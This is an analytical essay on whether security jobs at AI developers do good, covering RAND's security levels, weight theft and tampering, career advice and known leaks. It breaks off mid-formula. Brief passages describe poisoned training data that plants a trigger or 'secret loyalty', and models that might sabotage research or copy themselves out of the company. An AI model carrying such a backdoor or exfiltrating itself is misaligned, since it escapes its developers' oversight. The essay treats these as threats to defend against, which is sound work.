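# Are Information Security Careers at AI Developers Robustly Positive?

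## What do security staff at AI developers protect?

Information security is the work of keeping computer systems, and the information on them, private, unaltered and available to the people who need them. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ people to do this work. Much of this work is the same as at a bank, such as managing logins, patching software, watching for intruders and investigating colleagues who copy files without a good reason. But security staff at AI developers also guard the file that holds a trained model, which is very expensive to produce and which a thief can use almost at once.

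Career advisers concerned with AI risk have long recommended security jobs at AI developers. They usually argue that the work does good in almost any scenario, even at a company the applicant distrusts. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the staff protect, whom they protect it from, and how they divide the work.

### Model weights

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called *model weights*. The numbers are random at the start of training. The model makes predictions about a huge body of text, and an algorithm nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This cycle repeats many times on thousands of specialised chips. To run the trained model, a computer needs the file of weights and a description of how the numbers combine, called the architecture.

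Producing a model's weights costs far more than running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, centres on that gap. Developing a comparable model from scratch means paying for chips, data and research. The report cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture, which a skilled person might work out from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

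Anyone who holds stolen weights can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI systems from the most capable states, made both points in her conference talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025).

The size of the file helps the defenders. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes. A thief can copy a two-terabyte file in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If hardware caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives somebody a fair chance of noticing. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought they were an excellent tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought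 they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate work.

### What else is worth stealing or altering

Security staff also protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report from RAND, examines the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ones fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party, so their size doesn't protect them. They are also spread across documents, chat messages, laptops and people's heads, so security staff can't protect them by securing a single location.

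Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. A criminal gang would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a rival company or a state with its own AI programme might well prefer the technique.

Attackers might steal source code for the techniques in it, or alter it because it runs everything else. Training data is a less obvious target for theft, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. The greater worry is that an attacker will add something to it. Credentials, meaning the passwords and cryptographic keys that prove who someone is, matter because they give access to the rest. They can leak from unlikely places. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that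 stores other people's passwords. The break-in there began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though the software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

### From the data centre to the customer

Security work on a model begins before training, with the hardware. A tampered chip or circuit board would operate below every software defence. Anthropic's data-centre security team covers the company's own facilities "from the physical facility up to the booted node" (a machine that has started and is ready for work). Its work includes checking that hardware is trustworthy before it arrives. The team in OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* advertisement has the similar task of making bare machines verifiable. Other staff design the physical protection of the buildings.

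During training, infrastructure engineers take over. At OpenAI, they protect the chip clusters, the firmware (software built into the hardware), the networks and storage, and the access routes to the model weights. Identity engineers decide which people and programs may use those routes. They give each engineer and program its own credentials and replace them regularly, so that a stolen credential soon stops working.

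Protecting the weights gets harder once researchers start to use the model, because many colleagues then have good reasons to access them, such as fine-tuning the model, testing it and studying its inner workings. RAND recommends letting them do this only through software with a narrow interface that returns results and makes copying the weights difficult. Detection and response engineers still monitor activity. They write rules that raise an alarm when, for example, an account reads far more data than usual, and they investigate the alarms. At Anthropic, they handle incidents ranging from outside attacks to insider threats, meaning theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access. Larger security departments have specialists who work only on insider threats.

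Developers also use their own models internally, and a model with broad access is a kind of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant may show an employee material they have no permission to see. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts models that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the company as a distinct insider threat, though its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

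Most customers use a model through an online interface, sending and receiving text while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An attacker can still copy the model's abilities without the weights by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Application security engineers look for flaws in the customer-facing software. Some customers instead run the model on their own machines, so the developer depends on their security as well as its own.

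Two kinds of staff work along the whole route. Red teams attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, using the same skills a thief would use, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Policy and compliance staff organise the work needed to meet the organisation's security commitments. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have, including security. Anthropic has advertised for a programme manager to carry out the security commitments in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, across engineering, research and compliance teams "on aggressive timelines".

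### RAND's five security levels

The amount of protection needed depends on the attacker. For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which ones each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and defined a security level to match each class. The table shortens RAND's definitions and includes one of the many measures RAND adds at each level.

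| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | One required measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
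| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes everything from SL1 to SL3. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND grouped disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, and noted that insiders are among the biggest risks remaining at SL2. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and expects real losses in convenience and productivity from SL4 upwards.

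RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed informally that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3.

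RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. It is therefore safest to read "SL4" or "SL5" as a goal, defined by the kind of attacker to be stopped, and the measures listed under it as an informed guess about how to reach that goal.

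### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security specialists distinguish three goals. *Confidentiality* means that no unauthorised person reads or copies something, *integrity* that nobody secretly alters it, and *availability* that it works when its owners need it. Weight security means keeping a model's weights confidential, and RAND's 2024 levels measure only that. RAND considered integrity and availability important but outside its scope. A developer could therefore meet RAND's SL5 and have no weights stolen, yet still sell a model that an intruder had altered.

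An attacker who adds the right examples to a model's training data may produce a model that behaves normally until it encounters a certain phrase, and then does something harmful. One danger described in *AI security*, a 2026 review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group. An intruder or an employee acting alone could put one in a model.

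Theft and tampering also call for different defences. Thiergart and colleagues propose to keep weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of an already isolated network, with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. That limit makes it harder to copy the weights out, but it doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in. For incoming data, they prescribe a holding area where software and then people inspect it, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Other measures protect against both theft and tampering. If the machines that hold the weights run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, an intruder will find it harder to copy or change the weights.

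Availability gets the least attention of the three, and RAND deliberately gives some of it up at SL5 by barring engineers from plugging outside devices into the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. Thiergart argued that sabotage could matter a great deal once AI systems do most AI research, because a developer that loses weeks to it might never catch up. She also said that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be.

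### Three jobs as advertised

Anthropic's advertisement for a *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), last updated in August, describes an identity and infrastructure job. The engineer designs systems that protect model weights, customer data and training data, manages the issuing of credentials across several cloud providers, and hardens the pipeline that turns engineers' code into running software. Anthropic wants at least eight years of software engineering experience with deep security expertise and offers $405,000 to $485,000 a year.

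OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* writes and tunes detection rules, looks for misuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and supplies evidence to the human resources and legal departments. OpenAI asks for five or more years of experience in detection, response or insider risk, and pays $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity.

The third post, Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, is experimental. The company offers the same salary as for its staff engineer, asks for seven years' experience, and assigns projects that last about six months and may fail. One project is a mock research environment under extreme isolation, where the engineer measures how much the isolation reduces productivity. Another tests whether zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could show that the model in use is the one the company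 meant to run. The first project is mainly about preventing theft and the second about integrity.

None of the three advertisements requires prior work on AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier for a security professional to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to learn security. But the title "security engineer" does not show which asset a new hire will protect. The Anthropic staff engineer will be responsible for one or two of four areas, depending on the person's strengths and the team's priorities, so one recruit might work on access to the weights while another secures the tools that engineers use to ship products. 80,000 Hours cautions that many jobs in the field are "conventional cybersecurity with AI tools", which it considers useful but much less neglected.

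## Who says this work is good in almost every scenario, and what would make it so?

The advice to take security jobs at AI developers comes mostly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their careers and donations. The earliest version of this advice was more cautious than "good in almost every scenario". The claim that the work helps even at a company the applicant distrusts came later, and the argument for it is spread across several texts.

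### From "if" to "regardless"

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser made an early case in 2019 in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Both then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They expected states and other attackers to go after leading AI projects with growing skill. They feared that a malicious or careless thief might be the first to deploy an extremely powerful system, and that the threat of theft might make everyone hurry, leaving too little time for safety research and testing. They add in a footnote that even a company with a comfortable lead will be more willing to invest in safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

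Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded that a new recruit could do a lot of good "if they are better than their replacement", or if they understand the dangers of AI better than the replacement would. Such a person might also get a developer to take accidents more seriously. But Zabel and Muehlhauser made no claim about reckless employers, and they were "especially wary of making strong recommendations" because they did not know what the training would involve or how many people would succeed at it.

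Jarrah Bloomfield wrote in a career review for 80,000 Hours, cross-posted to a discussion forum in January 2023, that security "can be a safe option because there may be less risk" of having a negative impact than in other technology jobs. Bloomfield reasoned that the harm from a hack often falls on outsiders, such as customers who trusted the company with private information, so preventing attacks helps even when it is unclear whether the company does any good.

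That is a good reason in ordinary cybersecurity. If a hospital chain is badly run, its patients are still harmed when someone publishes their records. The same is true of the customer data that AI developers hold. The reason applies less clearly to model weights, because the weights themselves might do the damage, and the company is going to use them.

Bloomfield also warned that many organisations maintain security departments mainly to satisfy regulators and business customers. This can produce "security theatre", and security professionals often realise that they are changing very little. In this account, the disappointing outcome is a wasted career rather than a harmful one.

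In April 2023 the charity 80,000 Hours added information security to its top career recommendations. Its *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argued that theft could give reckless actors a careful developer's technology, that poor security might contribute to technological races, and that AI companies found these jobs hard to fill. It also mentioned "limited personal downsides", since the skills are in demand elsewhere. This last point is about the applicant's prospects, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about the work's effect on other people. Someone who leaves an AI developer after five years with an excellent CV has taken little personal risk, even if their work there did no good for anyone else.

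Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the most sweeping version of this claim in a 2023 interview that reappears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He had thought through many ways the future could go well, and almost all of them included a part where "no evil person steals the AI weights". Whether someone worries about AI systems with bad goals, about weapons, or even about suffering inside computers, he argued, they would not want any state to be able to take a powerful system and retrain it as it pleased. Security therefore seemed to him "quite robustly important".

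Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, mostly agreed but raised two possible objections. The greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a large state would happily pay, and a partial improvement might only give false comfort. Karnofsky answered that security is a matter of degree. A thief who needs several more months may end up with a model that the developer has already surpassed, and difficult operations sometimes fail. He also thought that having many excellent security people all say the model was unsafe would make everyone less comfortable than they are now. That seems right as long as the people in charge listen to them.

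The argument from good futures has a gap, though. It may well be true that nobody steals the weights in almost every good future, but strong security could also feature in plenty of bad ones. Nearly every good future with AI also contains working data centres, yet few people conclude that building them is good in every scenario. Karnofsky's case also depends partly on who owns the model, since he said that he wanted "people with good values controlling more of the more powerful AI systems".

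80,000 Hours later dropped that dependence. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) tells readers to avoid most jobs at leading developers unless they feel very good about the company's leadership, because most of those jobs speed up the creation of dangerous systems. Security is among the exceptions. The charity tentatively thinks that protecting powerful systems does good "regardless of how responsible the company is overall", unlike work in communications. It reasons that some roles target a particular danger, so a person in one of them can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

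These sources are not independent. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours before publishing it. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and its co-founder Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. These connections, which 80,000 Hours discloses, don't make the advice wrong, but they make the sources' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

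### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), asked the charity in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* to stop sending people to OpenAI. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI but, by Arnold's account, delivered far less. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, and several people had left because they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

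Raemon anticipated the reply that security jobs are different, because OpenAI clearly needs competent people in them and they might be worthwhile even without a good safety culture. He found this "somewhat plausible" but still wanted all OpenAI job listings removed. He thought OpenAI had exploited the effective altruism community and could find good security people without the community's help if it wanted them. Neither reason concerns how weight security affects the world.

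Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and had already limited the listings to security and direct safety work. He kept the security jobs partly because even a reckless company does not want its model to reach competitors, so it has a motive to let its security staff do their work. 80,000 Hours also thought it "still good for the world if their models don't leak".

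The first of these reasons distinguishes security from safety research. Raemon worried that a developer could label commercial work "alignment", and put the chance of this at 60% for one research job that OpenAI was advertising. A company has less reason to fake work on securing its model weights, because it suffers when someone steals its model. But its self-interest doesn't extend to all the harm a theft could do to others. In the discussion under Bloomfield's review, one participant described asking the security chief of a large technology company about the damage that leaked AI models could do to the world. One of the chief's recommendations was that AI labs should buy cyber insurance, which protects the company from the cost of a theft but doesn't protect anyone else.

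Raemon called Barnes's view on security "at least a reasonable position to hold" and disagreed only weakly, for reasons that "don't seem worth getting into here". The long discussion that followed was mostly about safety research and about whether listing a job amounts to endorsing the employer. One of OpenAI's harshest critics there, who posts as Habryka, drafted a warning label comparing work at OpenAI to working at a tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm. Habryka still made an exception for computer security and safety roles when advising against working there, but gave no argument for excepting security.

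In August 2024 Barnes reported that the job board would describe particular OpenAI jobs as ones it "posts", no longer as ones it "recommends". It would also link to "concerns about doing harm" at leading developers and mention worries about how OpenAI treats its staff. The board continued to list the security jobs.

### What the advisers say in 2026

They were still there in March 2026. The board's page on the company, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, advises against almost all roles there and expresses confidence only in those in safety and security. It argues that OpenAI may build human-level AI within a decade, in which case this work could matter enormously. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, a site for the same readership, has listed a data-centre security job at OpenAI under "Direct high impact on an important cause". It has also listed a security opening at xAI, Elon Musk's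 AI company.

The 2026 review of AI security by 80,000 Hours is more guarded in one respect. It omits Bloomfield's sentence about a safe option, although it thanks Bloomfield in its acknowledgements. It also concedes that "Secure, aligned AI could still become the focus of an arms race", and that whoever controls such a system could use it to seize power across the world. This is too little to call a retraction, since the new review covers narrower ground than the old one, does not explain the omission, and warmly recommends the work to people with security experience.

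Oddly, the review's list of downsides omits the possibility that the work could make things worse. The downsides it lists are that the field is young, colleagues may know little about security, the work may date quickly, and whatever a person builds may get little use. To address arms races and power grabs, the review recommends that security specialists work on verification, meaning ways for rivals to check which models the other side has or is training, so that companies and governments can agree on limits and trust that others keep them. That may be an excellent use of a security career, but it is a different job, and the recommendation does not help someone offered a job guarding one company's weights.

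### The argument in four premises

Put together, the advice comes to something like this:

1. Without better security, someone will probably steal an important model or tamper with it.
2. That would be bad in nearly every plausible scenario.
3. One additional employee makes it less likely.
4. No side effect of that employee's work outweighs the gain.

Everyone quoted so far accepts the first premise. The early texts are mainly about preventing theft, but by July 2025 Karnofsky was putting as much weight on preventing tampering. The summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, describes Anthropic's security improvements as aimed at preventing sabotage and hidden backdoors, and "not just model weight theft". This helps the argument, since it is hard to think of a scenario in which the world benefits from a model that secretly follows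 a stranger's instructions.

The second premise is the one that lets an applicant ignore the employer's character. A thief who copies a model does not take it away from its owner, so even if the company is as reckless as the thief, the theft leaves two reckless organisations with the model instead of one. This is the best way to make sense of Barnes's position, and it requires no trust in OpenAI. There are exceptions, since a second holder might restrain the first, or the owner might have been about to publish the weights anyway. But the premise applies only to "nearly every" scenario, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

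Zabel and Muehlhauser make their claim conditional on the third premise, and Bloomfield's warning about security theatre implies that this premise sometimes fails. A person can hold a security job for years without making theft any less likely.

The fourth premise gets the least attention. The 2019 footnote describes one welcome side effect, which is that a company that feels secure takes more time over its checks. But it might also go ahead with a model that it would otherwise have held back. Rivals might race harder, power might become concentrated in a few hands, and staff might take offensive security skills to worse employers. The 80,000 Hours article on working at AI companies counts "just generally making the company more successful" among the ways a job speeds up dangerous AI, though it doesn't apply this point to security. Some security work does make a company more successful, for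 example by meeting the standards that large customers require before signing a contract.

A little algebra shows why so much depends on the fourth premise. Let *p* be the probability of a theft if the employee never joins, *r* the fraction by which the employee reduces that probability, *H* the harm that a theft would do, and *S* the harm from side effects. The net value of taking the job is then

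*p* × *r* × *H* − *S*.

If the work has no side effects, *S* is zero, and the result cannot be negative as long as theft is harmful. The benefit shrinks if theft is unlikely or the employee is ineffective, and it is zero if the employee achieves nothing. This reasoning underlies the idea that the work is a safe option, and it fits Bloomfield's view that the main danger is wasting one's time.

Once *S* is above zero, the other quantities matter much more. In an invented example, a theft would do 1,000 units of harm, the employee reduces its probability by a thousandth of its value, and the side effects do 0.2 units of harm. The job is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 if the theft had a 50% chance of happening, but 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 if it had a 10% chance. Wiblin's worry about false comfort is the case in which *r* is close to zero and *S* is not.

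It is tempting to reply that one employee's side effects must be tiny too. For some of them this is true. If a company takes more risks because its models really have become harder to steal, then someone who adds a thousandth of the security also adds about a thousandth of the extra risk. We can write *S* as *r* × *s*, where *s* is the harm that would follow if the company stopped theft completely. The net value becomes

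*r* × (*p* × *H* − *s*).

Here *r* affects how much the job matters but not whether it is good or bad. An applicant asking whether their work would help should therefore reach the same answer as a government asking whether better security at that company would help. Other side effects do not shrink with *r*. For example, someone with a strong reputation may reassure outsiders by joining a company, which can do harm even if the company's defences do not improve.

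### Three meanings of "robustly positive"

The four premises do not say how strong the conclusion is supposed to be. "Robustly positive" could mean at least three things.

It could mean that the job is *never harmful*, so that it doesn't make the world worse in any plausible scenario. Karnofsky's remark about good futures can give this impression, but hardly any job would meet that standard. A single believable scenario in which security work backfires, however unlikely, is enough to refute the claim.

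Calling the job robustly positive could mean that it has *positive expected value on every reasonable forecast*. Expected value is the sum of each scenario's value multiplied by its probability. On this reading, the job may do harm in some scenarios, as long as nobody with sensible probabilities would expect it to do harm overall.

Or it could mean that the job carries only a *small chance of large harm*. This meaning is closest to Bloomfield's sentence, but Bloomfield writes only of "less risk" than in other technology jobs. The job could be less risky than many of those and still not be good.

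If Jeff Kaufman has described it correctly, the job board uses a lower standard than any of these. Kaufman, who took part in the 2024 discussion, thought that the board should list a job if it might be among the best options for the right person "under some combinations of values and world models" that the board's staff find plausible. Because the job doesn't have to look good under all of those combinations, it could meet this standard and still look harmful to many careful people. A listing is therefore not evidence that the job is robustly positive.

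An example with invented numbers shows how the three meanings differ. In it, a security job can turn out in only three ways. Each outcome's value is the difference from what would have happened without the employee, and an optimist and a pessimist disagree about how likely each outcome is.

| Scenario | Value | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps to stop a thief who would have misused the model | +10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
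| The developer feels secure and takes more risks | −4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| A small group uses the well-guarded model to seize power | −6 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| **Expected value** | | **+4.1** | **−2.0** |

The optimist's sum is 6 − 1 − 0.9 = 4.1, and the pessimist's is 2 − 1.6 − 2.4 = −2.0. The two people agree about what would happen in each scenario, so the job's expected value changes from positive to negative only because they disagree about how likely each scenario is.

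The job is not "never harmful", since even the optimist sees a 40% chance that it makes things worse. Whether the chance of large harm is small depends on where "large" begins. If it begins at −5, the optimist puts that chance at 15% and the pessimist at 40%. If it begins at −10, both put it at zero and the job passes, even though the pessimist thinks it will probably do some harm.

For choosing a career, expected value across reasonable forecasts is the most useful of the three. It allows for some risk, which any worthwhile job involves, and it prevents an adviser from winning the argument by picking convenient probabilities. In the example, the job fails if both forecasts are reasonable. Dividing all the values by a thousand, to represent one employee in a large department, gives +0.0041 and −0.002, so the forecasts still disagree about whether the job's expected value is positive.

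### When reasonable people disagree about the odds

Decision analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on a model of what produces them. Analysts often respond by looking for an option that does acceptably well on many forecasts, rather than the best option on one.

Some philosophers treat an uncertain person's state of mind in a similar way. On their view, the evidence about questions like the future of AI may be too weak to justify an exact probability like 0.6, so a reasonable person holds a whole set of estimates at once. This set is like a committee with one member for each estimate. The person can call the job robustly positive if every member expects it to do good, and should turn it down if they all expect harm. In the example, the optimist and the pessimist are both on the committee, so its members disagree.

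When the committee is split, a rule that requires unanimity gives no answer about whether the person should take the job. This is different from finding the two options equally good. Suppose the person would also donate part of the salary, which adds 0.1 to the value of taking the job in every scenario. If the two options had been exactly equal, this bonus would make taking the job better. But the expected values only rise to +4.2 and −1.9, so the committee is still split.

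Other rules do produce an answer. A very cautious person might judge each option by the committee's most pessimistic member and decline, since −2.0 is worse than the zero from doing nothing. Someone else might weight the two forecasts equally, get +1.05 and accept. But equal weighting relies on a single set of probabilities again, and the person adopted the committee because no single set seemed justified.

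The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes between simple and complex *cluelessness* about the consequences of an act. Helping a stranger across the road involves the simple kind. It may delay a driver, change whom the driver meets that evening and so alter who exists a century later, but we have no reason to expect these remote effects to be bad rather than good, so it seems fair to ignore them. In the complex kind, there are specific reasons to expect large benefits and specific reasons to expect large harms, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Security work at an AI developer looks like the complex kind. It might prevent a thief from misusing the model, but it might also make the company more reckless, and we cannot assume that these effects cancel out.

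If a job had to have positive expected value under every conceivable forecast, none would pass, because someone can always imagine probabilities on which teaching or nursing does harm. So the word "reasonable" has to exclude some forecasts, and the exclusions should be based on evidence. In the example, the job has positive expected value if the good scenario has a probability above 37.5%, however the remaining probability is divided between the two bad ones. Below about 28.6%, the expected value is negative however the rest is divided. In between, the answer depends on which of the two bad scenarios is more likely. With these values, an adviser could defend the claim by showing that no reasonable forecast puts the good scenario at 37.5% or less, even if security work sometimes backfires.

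The real values and probabilities are unknown. All three readings also compare the job with not taking it, whereas most people with these skills are choosing between several offers. 80,000 Hours points out that government institutes, think tanks and non-profit research groups now offer many ways to reduce the same risks, often with fewer of the downsides. Even a security engineer who is sure that guarding a company's weights does some good might do more by working on verification elsewhere.

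## How exposed are AI developers, and what does one more hire change?

Experience is relevant to two of the four premises behind the advice. One is that without better security, someone will probably steal or alter an important model. The other is that one more employee makes this less likely. Since 2022, employees and outsiders have taken designs, code and other secrets from leading AI developers. None of the best-documented cases involves a thief copying model weights from a leading developer's own servers.

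### What has got out so far

The most fully documented case is from Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Prosecutors said that within weeks of first copying files, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China. The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. They included blueprints for chips that Google designs so it can buy fewer from Nvidia.

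The public knows all this because the case went to trial. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he was helping the Chinese state (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and in September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

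The court record now supports the view that an employee stole for his own business, though people often cite the case as an example of Chinese state espionage. The case is still not reassuring about Google. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet they went on for about eleven months at a company that, as Thiergart remarked, most people regard as a leader in security.

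Much less is public about a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. Hackers reportedly took secrets about its products, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* relied on other press reports, and OpenAI had not confirmed the details when the article was published.

In its best-known leak, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026 because of a software packaging error. The leak exposed proprietary techniques and internal plans. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident database, covers both the leak and Anthropic's separate accusation that Chinese firms used networks of mass accounts to extract Claude's abilities, a practice called distillation. The evidence for this accusation comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the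 matter but is also best placed to see the traffic.

Weights have leaked too, but from people the developer had already given them to. Meta was sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023 when someone posted the files online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

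These cases call for quite different kinds of security work:

| What got out | Route | Work that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chip and data-centre designs | An employee copied documents to a personal account | Insider-threat detection, narrower access to documents |
| OpenAI's product secrets | Outside intruders | Access control, intrusion detection |
| Claude Code's source code | A mistake in publishing software | Checks on each release |
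| Claude's abilities | Large numbers of customer accounts | Account checks, monitoring of unusual use |
| LLaMA's and Mistral's weights | Outside recipients | Stricter terms and fewer copies for recipients |

An isolated vault for weights, the centrepiece of most plans for SL4 and SL5, would have made little difference to any of these five incidents. The vault is meant to stop a kind of theft that would be worse than any of them, so they are not a reason to reject it. But an applicant who wants to prevent the kinds of loss developers are known to have suffered should also consider insider-threat and access-control teams.

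The public record is also incomplete. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that no law in force required developers to publicly disclose incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, whereas California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Breach laws protect people whose personal records leak, so a theft of weights does not necessarily trigger them. The developer might not even know that its weights were stolen. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argued that victims never detect most attacks by states. He noted that few of the targets named in leaked US National Security Agency files ever appeared in public reports of hacking. He expected that states had already stolen model weights or other important secrets from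 AI companies.

That is a guess, but the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against it. If nine out of ten state thefts stay hidden, there is a 90% chance of seeing no public case after one theft, compared with 100% if none has happened. The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who tend to sell or boast about what they take.

### The distance to SL5

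Developers do not publish which of RAND's security levels they meet. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in early 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart made nearly the same guess in May 2025, but added that a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on SL4 and that some were much further behind. Neither guess is based on a published audit, and both come from people who campaign for stronger security. Thiergart's is now eighteen months old, and companies have kept hiring since.

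If the guesses are still roughly right, a typical developer can stop opportunists but can't reliably stop a well-funded criminal gang or a dishonest employee. A state that made the theft a priority would probably succeed.

How long SL5 would take is even less certain. Ladish cited RAND's estimate that some of the necessary research and development might take up to five years, but said he did not know enough to judge it. Five years from 2024 is 2029, about when the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 available as an option. Thiergart wanted most of the building work done within one to two years and thought the effort was already "probably about three years late".

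Only part of the difficulty is technical. Thiergart argued that governments know how to protect secrets at this level but that their methods do not suit AI companies. American security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' key engineers are not US citizens. Dividing information into strict compartments would slow research more than the companies could tolerate. Housing researchers next to a remote data centre in the desert would solve some problems, but they would refuse to move there. Nobody has yet shown that a developer could keep serving customers from a system at SL5.

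An engineer who joins a developer in 2027 should therefore expect to spend several years at a company that the most capable states can steal from. The work can still matter in those years, because raising a company from SL2 to SL3 shuts out many gangs and makes it harder for an employee acting alone to steal. Thiergart was also confident that defenders could make attacks "a lot more expensive" even if they did not reach SL5. However, the engineer should not claim credit for stopping a state while the company is still working on defences against criminals.

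### Would the company have hired someone anyway?

A developer that has spent a fortune on a model has a financial reason to protect it, even without idealistic employees urging it to. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022, including Ladish, to a few dozen people by early 2024, and the company planned to double it soon after. Salaries above $400,000 for senior engineers suggest that hiring is not limited by money. So the first question about any vacancy is who would fill it if the applicant didn't.

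In the formula for the job's value, *p* × *r* × *H* − *S*, the answer affects *r*, the fraction by which the employee reduces the probability of theft. Let *a* be the reduction that the applicant would achieve in the post, *b* the reduction that the next-best candidate would achieve, and *q* the probability that the company would find that candidate. Then, roughly,

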